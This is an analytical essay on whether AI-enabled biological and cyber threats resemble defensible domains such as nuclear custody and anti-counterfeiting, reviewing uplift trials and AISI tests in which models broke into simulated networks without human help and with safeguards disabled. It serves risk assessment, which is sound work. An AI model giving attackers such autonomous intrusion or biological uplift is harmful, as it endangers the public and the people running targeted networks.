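# Whether AI-enabled biological and cyber threats share the features of defensible domains

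## What makes nuclear custody and banknotes so hard to defeat?

An AI-enabled biological attack is the deliberate spread of a disease-causing organism or a toxin by people who used an AI system for some of the work, for instance to make up for scientific training they lack. An AI-enabled cyberattack breaks into computers or disrupts them, with an AI system doing some of the work that would otherwise require a skilled hacker, such as finding a flaw in a program. Biological attacks and cyberattacks are not new, but AI may add uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the other resources available.

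In a few areas, called defensible domains, defenders have kept successful attacks very rare for decades, even against determined adversaries who adapt. Thieves seldom obtain the material for a nuclear weapon, and counterfeits have never been more than a tiny share of euro banknotes. Whether defenses against AI-enabled biological attacks and cyberattacks could ever work as well depends on what made these two records possible. The explanation isn't obvious, because guarding a plutonium store has almost nothing in common with tilting a fifty-euro note to check it.

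### Why bomb material stays where it is

Either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium can fuel a nuclear weapon. HEU is uranium that contains at least 20% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, writes in *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards* (2021) that more than 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, went into producing the material. He argues that most states and even some terrorist groups could make at least a crude bomb if they had enough of it. Because most of the difficulty lies in producing the material, governments have built their controls around that step. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),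 the UN system's nuclear inspectorate, cover only nuclear material, and export controls apply overwhelmingly to the technology for making it.

Defenders have far fewer advantages once nuclear material leaves storage. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, his testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Bunn (2002) said that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are not radioactive enough to be dangerous to carry off or easy to detect at a border. He concluded that the best defense is to prevent the theft. He also noted that biological and chemical weapons are different because their essential ingredients occur in nature.

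Guarding nuclear material at its source is feasible because few places hold it. At the beginning of 2025, the world had about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 tons of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that ranks countries on nuclear security, counted only 22 countries with a kilogram or more of these materials (NTI, 2023). There were 32 in 2012 (NTI, 2021), and the number fell while governments were trying to remove the material from wherever they could. Each country that gives up its last kilogram leaves fewer buildings to guard. Even before that effort, the number of buildings was manageable. The trafficking researchers Zaitseva and Steinhausler wrote of several hundred facilities worldwide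 with large quantities.

Officials can also weigh and count the stock, though not exactly. The United States estimates that it produced or acquired 111,700 kg of plutonium and can trace 109,300 kg of it, which leaves about 2,400 kg unexplained. Stanev and Fetter write in *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* that there is no evidence anyone stole any of this. They attribute most or all of the gap to old overestimates of production and underestimates of how much left in waste. But a 2% error on a stock of that size is more than a hundred times everything that police forces are publicly known to have seized, so the records alone cannot prove that nothing is missing.

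Adding up IPFM's figures shows that international safeguards or monitoring cover only about 173 of the 1,810 tons, under a tenth, and less than 1% of the HEU. Even that total includes about 15 tons of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but, in the panel's view, is probably not inspecting. Custody therefore depends mainly on national guards and bookkeeping, and on governments continuing to care about both. There are signs of slippage. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 ranking, the first decline in the ranking's history.

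### The record of nuclear theft

The closest thing to a public record of failures is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA considers 3,147 of these unlikely to be linked to trafficking or malicious use and 359 probably linked, and it cannot tell for the other 1,120. The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, almost 55% of which happened during authorized transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

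Most of the stolen or missing items are radioactive sources of the kind that hospitals use for treatment and factories use for measurement. Thieves often take them for the scrap metal. These sources can injure people and contaminate a building, but no one can make a nuclear explosion with them. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material. That category includes natural uranium and thorium as well as the two materials that matter here.

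The cases that bear on a bomb are far fewer, and the counts vary with who is counting and what they count:

- By the end of 2019 the IAEA had 290 incidents of trafficking or malicious intent on file, of which 12 included enriched uranium and two plutonium, according to Power Technology. This count is now nearly seven years old.
- States confirmed some 18 cases of theft or loss of HEU or plutonium between 1993 and 2007, a broader category than trafficking, according to Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*.
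- Adding open-source reports to the official ones, Zaitseva and Steinhausler arrived at 25 highly credible trafficking incidents, 17 of them confirmed by states.
- For 1992 to 2015, Stanev and Fetter list 21 well-documented seizures, with a combined weight of 19.72 kg.

By any of these counts, there were about two dozen cases in a quarter of a century, most involving a few grams. The IAEA dates the last seizure of a kilogram or more to 1994. These counts may slightly understate the problem. In 1998 the Russian security services reported that employees of a nuclear facility in Chelyabinsk had tried to divert 18.5 kg of HEU, almost as much as all the documented seizures together. Stanev and Fetter leave the case out of their main count because no one has definitively confirmed it.

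Custody has also failed outright against states that could make their own weapons material and so had no need to steal it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts nine nuclear-armed states, and four of them (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) are outside the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes. A government with enough money, territory and patience can build its own reactors and enrichment plants, and India and Pakistan are still producing weapons material, according to IPFM. Custody works because the material is too hard for a small group to make. Guarding existing stores doesn't stop an adversary that can make it, which leaves export control, inspection and diplomacy, whose record is much patchier.

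### Why forged notes stay rare

Authorities withdrew about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation, according to the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). In 2024 they withdrew 554,000, or 18 per million, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025). Twenty- and fifty-euro notes make up about 80% of the fakes.

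Anyone can buy a printer and try a forged banknote in any shop in the euro area, so there is no store of material to guard. Most fakes are stopped because several people and machines check each note in turn. The public can feel the paper, look at the design and tilt the note to see it change. Shops and banks run notes through sorting machines that the euro area's central banks have tested for their ability to recognize counterfeits. Central banks then check the notes that come back to them more strictly still. None of these layers is very good by itself. Among the worn or surplus notes that commercial banks send them, the US Federal Reserve Banks find $5–10 million a year in fakes that every earlier check missed. A Bank of Canada specialist also confirmed to two economists that cash machines do dispense forgeries.

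The economists are Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, who had data on more than 14 million counterfeit US notes, mostly from the Secret Service, and built a model to explain them. It has two linked parts. In the first, which they call a cat and mouse game, forgers choose how good a fake to make. Write Δ for the face value of the note, x for the number of fakes a forger prints, v for the chance that someone checking a fake catches it, and f(v) for the share of the print run that gets into circulation, which shrinks as v grows. A forger who makes fakes of quality q at cost c(q), and who can expect legal penalties worth L, earns

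f(v) · x · Δ − c(q) − L.

New forgers enter the trade as long as the expected profit is above zero, so in the long run it settles at zero. L is not small, since the Secret Service estimates that close to 99% of counterfeiting arrests end in conviction, and the model assumes that forgers always get caught eventually.

The second part, the hot potato game, is between honest people. Whoever accepts a fake and then fails to pass it on loses its face value, Δ. This happens when somebody hands over a fake (probability κ, the share of notes offered that are fake), the recipient misses it (probability 1 − v), and the next person or bank catches it (probability δ). The expected loss is κ(1 − v)δΔ, and people check notes more carefully until the extra effort outweighs the reduction in this loss. The more carefully others check, the more reason each person has to check too.

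This arrangement provides a great deal of policing for very little money. Quercioli and Smith use the rate at which fakes turn up to estimate the value of the time and attention people put into the last bit of care they take with each note. It peaks at about a quarter of a cent, for the $100 bill. The state's share is larger. They suggest that the US government spends perhaps $1.5 billion a year on defeating counterfeits, compared with direct losses to the domestic public of $80 million in 2011. The government also has to redesign the currency every seven to ten years.

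Making fakes easier to notice helps a great deal, at least for a time. Canada introduced colored notes one denomination at a time in the 1970s, and the rate at which fakes turned up in circulation fell by 93% for the $100 note and by 98% or 99% for each of the others. Color made bad copies obvious at a glance and forced forgers to find color printing equipment, which was rare in those years. By the late 1990s, such equipment was common. Digital copies made up a quarter of the fake $5 notes in circulation in 1995 and 98% in 2004.

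Britain's round £1 coin shows how such a system can decay. The Royal Mint issued it in 1983, and by the time it was replaced about one coin in 30 was a forgery, some 45 million in all, according to Central Banking's *UK launches new £1 coin*. Part of the explanation is surely that nobody inspects a pound coin. In Quercioli and Smith's model, people check less carefully as the face value falls, and hardly at all at the lowest values. The model also implies that forgers should avoid the very lowest values, because below a threshold of Δ = L / (x · f(0)) forgery is unprofitable even if no one checks. This fits the data for the US $1 bill, with about two fakes found per million notes in circulation. The pound coin was evidently above the threshold. The model does not cover coins, but a plausible reason is that a forger can make simple metal discs in very large numbers, which raises x and lowers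 the threshold, and that the design did not change for over thirty years.

The remedy was a new twelve-sided pound coin made of two metals, with an image that changes with the viewing angle, tiny lettering, and a hidden feature that machines can read at speed (The Royal Mint, *The importance of coin security features*). The mint launched it on 28 March 2017, more than three years after identifying the need, and the old coin stopped being legal tender on 15 October that year (The Royal Mint, *Counterfeit one pound coins*). South Africa also had to redesign its five-rand coin, after there were so many fakes by 2004 that people began refusing the coins, The Independent reported.

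### Detected failures and leak rates

The IAEA and the ECB both count detected failures, which isn't enough to calculate a leak rate, the share of attempts that get past a defense. An analyst would also need to know how many people tried and how many succeeded undetected, but thieves and forgers don't report their attempts or successes.

The ECB's figure is closer to a prevalence, the share of fakes among the notes in use, but it compares the fakes found during a year with the notes in circulation, so it misses any fake that hasn't been found. The figure for the old pound is a real prevalence, because the Royal Mint took random samples of coins from across the country and examined each one, as The Independent reported. Given this difference, the two figures don't establish that fakes were 2,000 times as common among pound coins as they are among euro notes, but the gap is so wide that no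 correction is likely to close it.

American data provide a rare measure of something close to a leak rate. By law, all counterfeit money must go to the Secret Service, which separates seized notes (S), confiscated before anyone spent them, from passed notes (P), found after someone had accepted them as real. If, over time, counterfeits are discovered about as fast as they are made, the share that gets into circulation is P / (S + P). That share was around 10% from 1970 to 1985 and around 80% from 2000 to 2007. Quercioli and Smith attribute the rise mainly to cheap digital printing. Over roughly the same decades, passed notes as a share of the currency rose by only 75%.

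So the leak rate rose roughly eightfold, while an ordinary shopper would hardly have noticed a difference. Both can be true only if the number of known fakes, seized and passed together, fell by well over half relative to the currency. The low number of fakes in American tills depended on the number of attempts and how quickly people removed the fakes that got through, as well as on the filter, so it didn't prove that the filter was good. A similar caution applies to any defense that is judged successful because it has few known failures.

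Nobody has data this good for nuclear material. Stanev and Fetter used the amount police have recovered to estimate how much might still be missing. If r is the weight recovered and x the weight still missing, the recovered share is r / (r + x). If we know nothing about that share and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that x is below some amount X is X / (X + r). With r at about 20 kg, this gives a 50% chance that less than 20 kg is still missing and a 75% chance that less than 60 kg is.

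They then refined the estimate using recovery rates from other black markets. Authorities recover an estimated 6–16% of heroin in the United States, 24–43% of cocaine and 4–19% of poached African ivory. If nuclear smuggling is similar, the median estimate rises to between 65 and 95 kg. Two other methods, based on how much the number of seizures varies from year to year and how often two seizures trace back to the same source, suggested a recovery rate of 15–20%. Finally, they allowed for large shipments that no one has intercepted, which about doubled the total to 90–250 kg outside government control, enough for up to ten weapons.

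That is a large extrapolation from 21 seizures, and the paper itself calls the assumptions highly questionable. The estimate depends mostly on the comparison with drugs, which is shaky. Heroin has millions of regular customers, while a person with stolen uranium has trouble finding even one buyer, who may well be an undercover policeman. On the other hand, a professional smuggler who knows what the material is worth would take more care than most and would be underrepresented among those caught. The estimate is more useful for showing how little the seizures settle, since the same 20 kg is compatible with almost nothing missing or with several bombs' worth.

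Nuclear theft may also be rare partly because there are few capable thieves. Most trafficking cases are opportunistic and show poor planning and little technical skill, according to an IAEA fact sheet summarized in Physics Today, although a few in the past decade looked better organized. The number of successful sales is unknown. A defense that has mostly faced amateurs has been tested less than its record seems to imply. A shortage of capable thieves is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given how much a terrorist group or an aspiring nuclear state would stand to gain, but public evidence doesn't show how much it contributes.

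### Five features

Five features help explain why nuclear custody and banknotes have been so hard to defeat. We chose both cases because they succeeded, so the features are hypotheses about what helps. So far, the only failures we have to test them against are the pound coin and the spread of nuclear weapons.

A chokepoint is a step that nearly every attacker must pass through and that few enough parties control for defenders to guard it. Both halves of the definition matter. For a terrorist group, getting hold of HEU or plutonium satisfies both, and for a government it fails the first, since a government can make its own. Forgery has half a chokepoint at best. Every fake has to get past a first recipient, but the possible recipients are the entire public. (Orders for synthetic DNA and the advanced chips behind AI are the obvious candidates in the two newer domains.)

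Cheap verification means that someone can check whether an item, order, customer or program is what it should be before it does harm, reliably enough to act on the result and at a low enough cost to check nearly everything. Banknotes meet this standard almost perfectly. The pound coin suggests that the person able to make the check must also have a reason to make it. In the nuclear case, a laboratory can easily identify plutonium, but present accounting cannot measure a whole national stock to within the amount needed for one bomb, and finding a small shielded package in ordinary traffic is harder still.

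Targets are bounded when the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could go for, is small and stable enough for defenders to list and protect every item. Nuclear stores meet this standard, and governments have worked to reduce their number. Nuclear material meets it less well in transit. Nearly 70% of the thefts in the IAEA database over the past decade happened in transit, and although most of those involved industrial and medical radioactive sources, nuclear material is presumably also more vulnerable when it moves. The euro's attack surface is not bounded. The ECB's figures imply that around 30 billion notes are in circulation, and a forger can try to pass a fake at any counter where people spend them.

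A failure is survivable when even a serious successful attack does limited harm that the system can absorb and repair, so defenders do not have to stop every attempt. The two benchmarks differ most in this respect. The 20 kg of weapons-usable material in the documented seizures is about 11 parts per million of today's world stock, close to the ECB's figure of 14 counterfeits per million banknotes. At that rate of counterfeiting, a few hundred thousand people lose the price of a meal or a tank of fuel, whereas 20 kg is most of the 25 kg of HEU that the IAEA treats as enough for a first weapon. Britain kept using its £1 coin even when 3% were forged. Since any defense that faces enough attempts will let some through, how good it has to be depends largely on how much harm a single failure does.

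Feedback from failures exists when defenders learn of failures soon after they happen, see enough of them to find a pattern, and can change the defense before many more attackers use the same gap. Central banks know within the year how many fakes turned up and in which denominations, and they redesign notes accordingly. Information alone is not enough, since the Royal Mint also had surveys of fakes but let the problem build for a long time before acting. Nuclear custodians see few failures, so they have little data to learn from. States also report incidents when they choose to, and the jump in the IAEA's figures from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025 came from late reports of older events. Even a few cases can be useful, though. Bunn points out that the known thefts of HEU and plutonium all involved insiders, so facility managers have reason to guard against their own staff as well as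 intruders.

The two benchmarks are nearly opposites. Nuclear custody depends on a chokepoint and a bounded set of targets, has only partial means of verification, and could not survive its worst failure. Currency has neither a chokepoint nor bounded targets, and relies on easy checks, small losses and constant correction. Each does well without something the other relies on, so neither record shows that any one of those features is necessary. Feedback is the only feature present in both, but nuclear custody has so little of it that two examples are weak grounds for calling it indispensable.

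The features also seem able to substitute for one another, within limits. Defenders can manage ruinous failures if attackers must pass through a few guarded chokepoints, or a lack of chokepoints if each failure is small and soon detected. Ruinous failures with no chokepoint would be the most worrying combination, and neither benchmark offers an example of people defending against it successfully.

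### Defensibility and the offense-defense balance

People who write about AI and security more often ask about the offense-defense balance. The term comes from international relations, where scholars use it to judge how likely conflict is and how opposing forces stand relative to each other. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) compare how easy it is to develop and use AI for attack and for defense, and how well each works. They also consider the effects of both on society as a whole, whereas the older literature looked at two rival states. They think attackers often have an initial advantage, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They also stress that the same AI system can favor attackers in one area and defenders in another, which is a good reason to consider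 biology and computing separately.

Defensibility differs from the offense-defense balance. The balance compares the two sides, and people usually want to know which way a new technology tips it. Defensibility is an absolute standard that requires successful attacks to be very rare and to stay rare for decades. A domain can meet that standard even when the balance favors attackers. Digital printing tipped the balance toward forgers in the 1990s, when the ratio of seized to passed notes fell by 80% in three years for the $5, $10 and $20 bills, but fakes remained about one in 10,000 US notes. Stolen plutonium is easy to hide and hard to find, which strongly favors the thief, but custody holds because so few people ever manage to steal any. Conversely, if better tools cut successful break-ins to a country's hospitals from a thousand a year to five hundred, the balance would move toward defense,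 but attacks would still be too common for the hospitals to count as a defensible domain.

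## How far has AI lowered the skill that attacks require?

Governments can lock up plutonium, but as Bunn pointed out, they cannot lock up the ingredients of a biological weapon, which occur in nature. They also cannot keep strangers away from the millions of computers connected to the internet. Yet deadly biological attacks are very rare, and a small number of governments and criminal groups are responsible for the most damaging cyberattacks. One explanation is that few people know how to carry out such attacks. If so, scarce skill has been an unplanned barrier for decades. That barrier may not last, because AI models provide skilled help.

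### The record of biological attacks

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money, members with science degrees and several years to work. It tried more than once to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but is not known to have killed anyone that way. Its March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

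Anthrax spores mailed to American news organizations and two senators in 2001 killed five people and sickened 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for many years at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had expertise and access that almost nobody else has.

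In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues that success in building bioweapons depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Even government programs had trouble repeating their own results at a new site when they sent the documents without the people who had done the work. Secrecy makes this worse by keeping colleagues from learning from one another. Aum fits this account well, since it had educated members and still failed. But the account rests on a handful of programs, most of them from before the internet, and poor management may explain some of the failures equally well.

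*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that the barrier is lower than this history suggests. It objects that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. By its estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks alone. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognize its common failures takes weeks to months. Only expert judgment, such as diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, takes years. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which a great many people have: American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

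Both sides accept that expert judgment is slow to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it. Aum's failures are some evidence that an attacker does, because the cult's trained scientists presumably had the basic skills. A chatbot can pass on judgment that an expert could have written down but never did. It can't give a beginner manual skill, although it can comment on a photograph of the result. How much it helps depends on whether the beginner lacked that judgment or manual skill, and only an experiment can show which.

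### The Active Site trial

The largest such experiment took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

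Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. The tasks together resembled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Staff taught participants laboratory safety and gave them four hours of training in using AI, but no scientific instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

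| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that cannot reproduce (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so AI made no measurable difference to the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was behind only on the last step of assembling DNA and ahead on the other 21. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices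 in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports 16 of 17 steps instead.

The main result is very imprecise because there were only nine successes. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that AI did not have a very large effect in mid-2025, but it only weakly rules against a modest effect.

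Even so, fewer participants finished than forecasters had predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for predictions before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, apparently because they underestimated how hard beginners find the work.

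The results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, a skill that experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. But more than 80% of each group failed to assemble DNA, and more than 80% failed to produce the virus, even though they worked in a stocked laboratory. The trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

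### What a 2025 result can show about 2026 models

The trial found that about 7% of novices can complete the core tasks in eight weeks with the internet alone. Experts had disagreed widely about this number. Because it does not depend on the AI models, any later trial can use it as a baseline, as one of the trial's senior authors points out in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

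The finding about AI help goes out of date much faster. Four leading models came out during the trial, according to the same post, which recommends repeating such trials every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, and the post says experienced staff are harder to find than money. It also warns that a trial measures the model and its users together, so it may understate how much the model could help a practiced user. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

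How far the result carries over to newer models depends on why AI failed to help. A better model would change little if beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill, but it might change a lot if they failed because the model gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organization RAND. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that a person can do entirely at a computer.

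The laboratory work may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21%. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that just 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked. On that count, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

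This is good evidence that bad advice was part of the problem, though 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or able than the others, in which case correct advice would have helped the others less. The internet group did slightly better on this task without any AI advice. Still, the part of the barrier that came from model errors has been shrinking.

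Newer evidence on biology comes mostly from work on paper or at a computer, where AI has a much larger effect than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and contrasts it with a test of specialized virology questions, on which the best model scored 43.8% and virologists working in their own fields scored 22.1%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. A table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows the same difference. People using Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 2.53 times as high as a control group, while two small laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants, found no clear effect.

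The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, has more worrying findings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, a result AISI checked in a laboratory. AISI also said that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That claim is compatible with the Active Site result, in which a few novices succeeded with AI and about as many without it.

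No completed laboratory trial of late-2026 models appears to be public. The AI developer Reflection has begun such trials, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but so far it has published only a small planning exercise, which found no statistically significant difference between its model and a competitor's. After seeing the Active Site result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 figure would mean almost no uplift, but the forecasters may have overcorrected because their earlier guesses were far too high.

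AI developers are also testing how much laboratory work a model could take over. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the company also had GPT-6.2 Astra attempt a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. Neither test measures what a malicious person could achieve. They matter because an attacker's lack of laboratory skill would stop being an obstacle if a machine did the hands-on work, and the Active Site trial could not have detected that kind of uplift.

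### Skill in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen entirely on computers, so they don't require lab skills such as keeping cells alive. Computer work is also where AI has helped most in biology, and in a cyberattack a model can carry out the attack itself instead of coaching a person through it, so the change has been fast. At the end of 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

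A year later AISI was testing models on whole networks, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

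Some of the test conditions favored the models. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. Whether developers can keep such abilities from malicious users is a question about control of models. Still, the success rate rose from zero to 100 percent, which shows that a null result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

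Real attackers are also using AI. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw before a patch exists, and finding such flaws has been one of the scarcest skills in the field. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding it first. This is a single case, and someone able to use AI this way may already have been a capable hacker.

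Most AI-assisted attacks are much less sophisticated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in them since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine hacking software built for security testing with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC says the attacks exploit no new weaknesses and the tools give a typical attacker nothing they could not already get. In a speech on 3 November 2026, the agency's chief said the danger comes from old flaws that attackers can now find and exploit on a far larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

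AI has made routine cyberattacks cheaper and faster, as real incidents already show. It can also do work that used to require an expert. AISI's tests show this clearly, but it has happened only occasionally in real attacks.

### Is intent scarcer than skill?

Skill may never have been the main barrier to biological attacks, because almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic. Many people have had laboratory training, but very few have used it to kill. The anthrax letters, the usual exception, were sent 25 years ago. If so few trained people want to carry out an attack, giving the skill to more people might not matter much.

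Aum is a counterexample, because it had the will, money and time for a biological attack but lacked the ability. It shows that skill has sometimes decided whether an attack succeeds. Nobody knows how many other such groups there have been, because people who consider a biological attack and give up leave no trace. The will to attack may also depend partly on the means. Someone who thinks a biological attack is impossible will plan something else, but might reconsider if it became easy. Still, most terrorists have kept to guns and bombs, which are simpler and serve their purposes.

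People with some training deserve more attention here than complete novices because they need less help, and AI could fill the gaps between their specialty and a neighboring one. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using its Claude chatbot for risky biology, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Such research can have legitimate aims, so these scientists were not necessarily would-be attackers. But the Active Site trial left out users like them, and studies of expert teams will be considerably harder to run, according to METR's post.

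The objection has little force in computing, where many people already want to attack and are limited by skill and labor. Extortion and theft are profitable, and governments have their own reasons to break into networks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### How many more people could attack?

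The number of capable attackers is roughly the number of people or groups willing to attack multiplied by the share of them with enough skill. If 1,000 are willing, raising that share from 1% to 10% increases the number of capable attackers from 10 to 100. If only 10 are willing, the same change also produces a tenfold increase, but the expected number rises only from 0.1 to 1.

For biology, the best measurement comes from the trial, in which mid-2025 models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Small gains could compound over a long project. If an attack required five independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial shows no sign of this compounding, since its estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.3, though with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. A single step that AI can't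 help with may also still stop nearly everyone.

Skill was therefore still a barrier to biological attacks in mid-2025, at least for beginners, about 95% of whom failed the core tasks even with AI. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) write that abilities once limited to state programs are increasingly available to others. That goes beyond the trial evidence on what novices could do with 2025 models, but it is probably right about the direction of change, particularly for people with some training. They also cite cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation, which the trial did not test. The barrier is probably lower now, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

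Defenders can no longer rely on a lack of skill to stop cyberattackers. A person who can get a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards has most of the expertise needed to break into a moderately well-defended network. One person can also run many copies of a model at once, so counting capable people understates the change. At $50 a run, a hundred attempts would cost $5,000.

More attempts raise the standard that every other defense must meet. The number of successful attacks equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, so if attempts rise tenfold, a defense that let through 1% must let through only 0.1% to keep the number of successes the same.

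## Is commercial DNA synthesis a chokepoint?

As skill becomes a weaker barrier to biological attacks, biosecurity researchers most often look to the sale of synthetic DNA as a place to stop them. A biologist who needs DNA can send its sequence to a provider, which builds the molecule and ships it. Nearly all customers want it for ordinary work, such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. A malicious customer could order part of a dangerous pathogen the same way, and synthesis screening is meant to catch that order before it ships. How much screening can achieve depends on whether attackers need to buy DNA and how many companies would sell it to them.

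### From order to shipment

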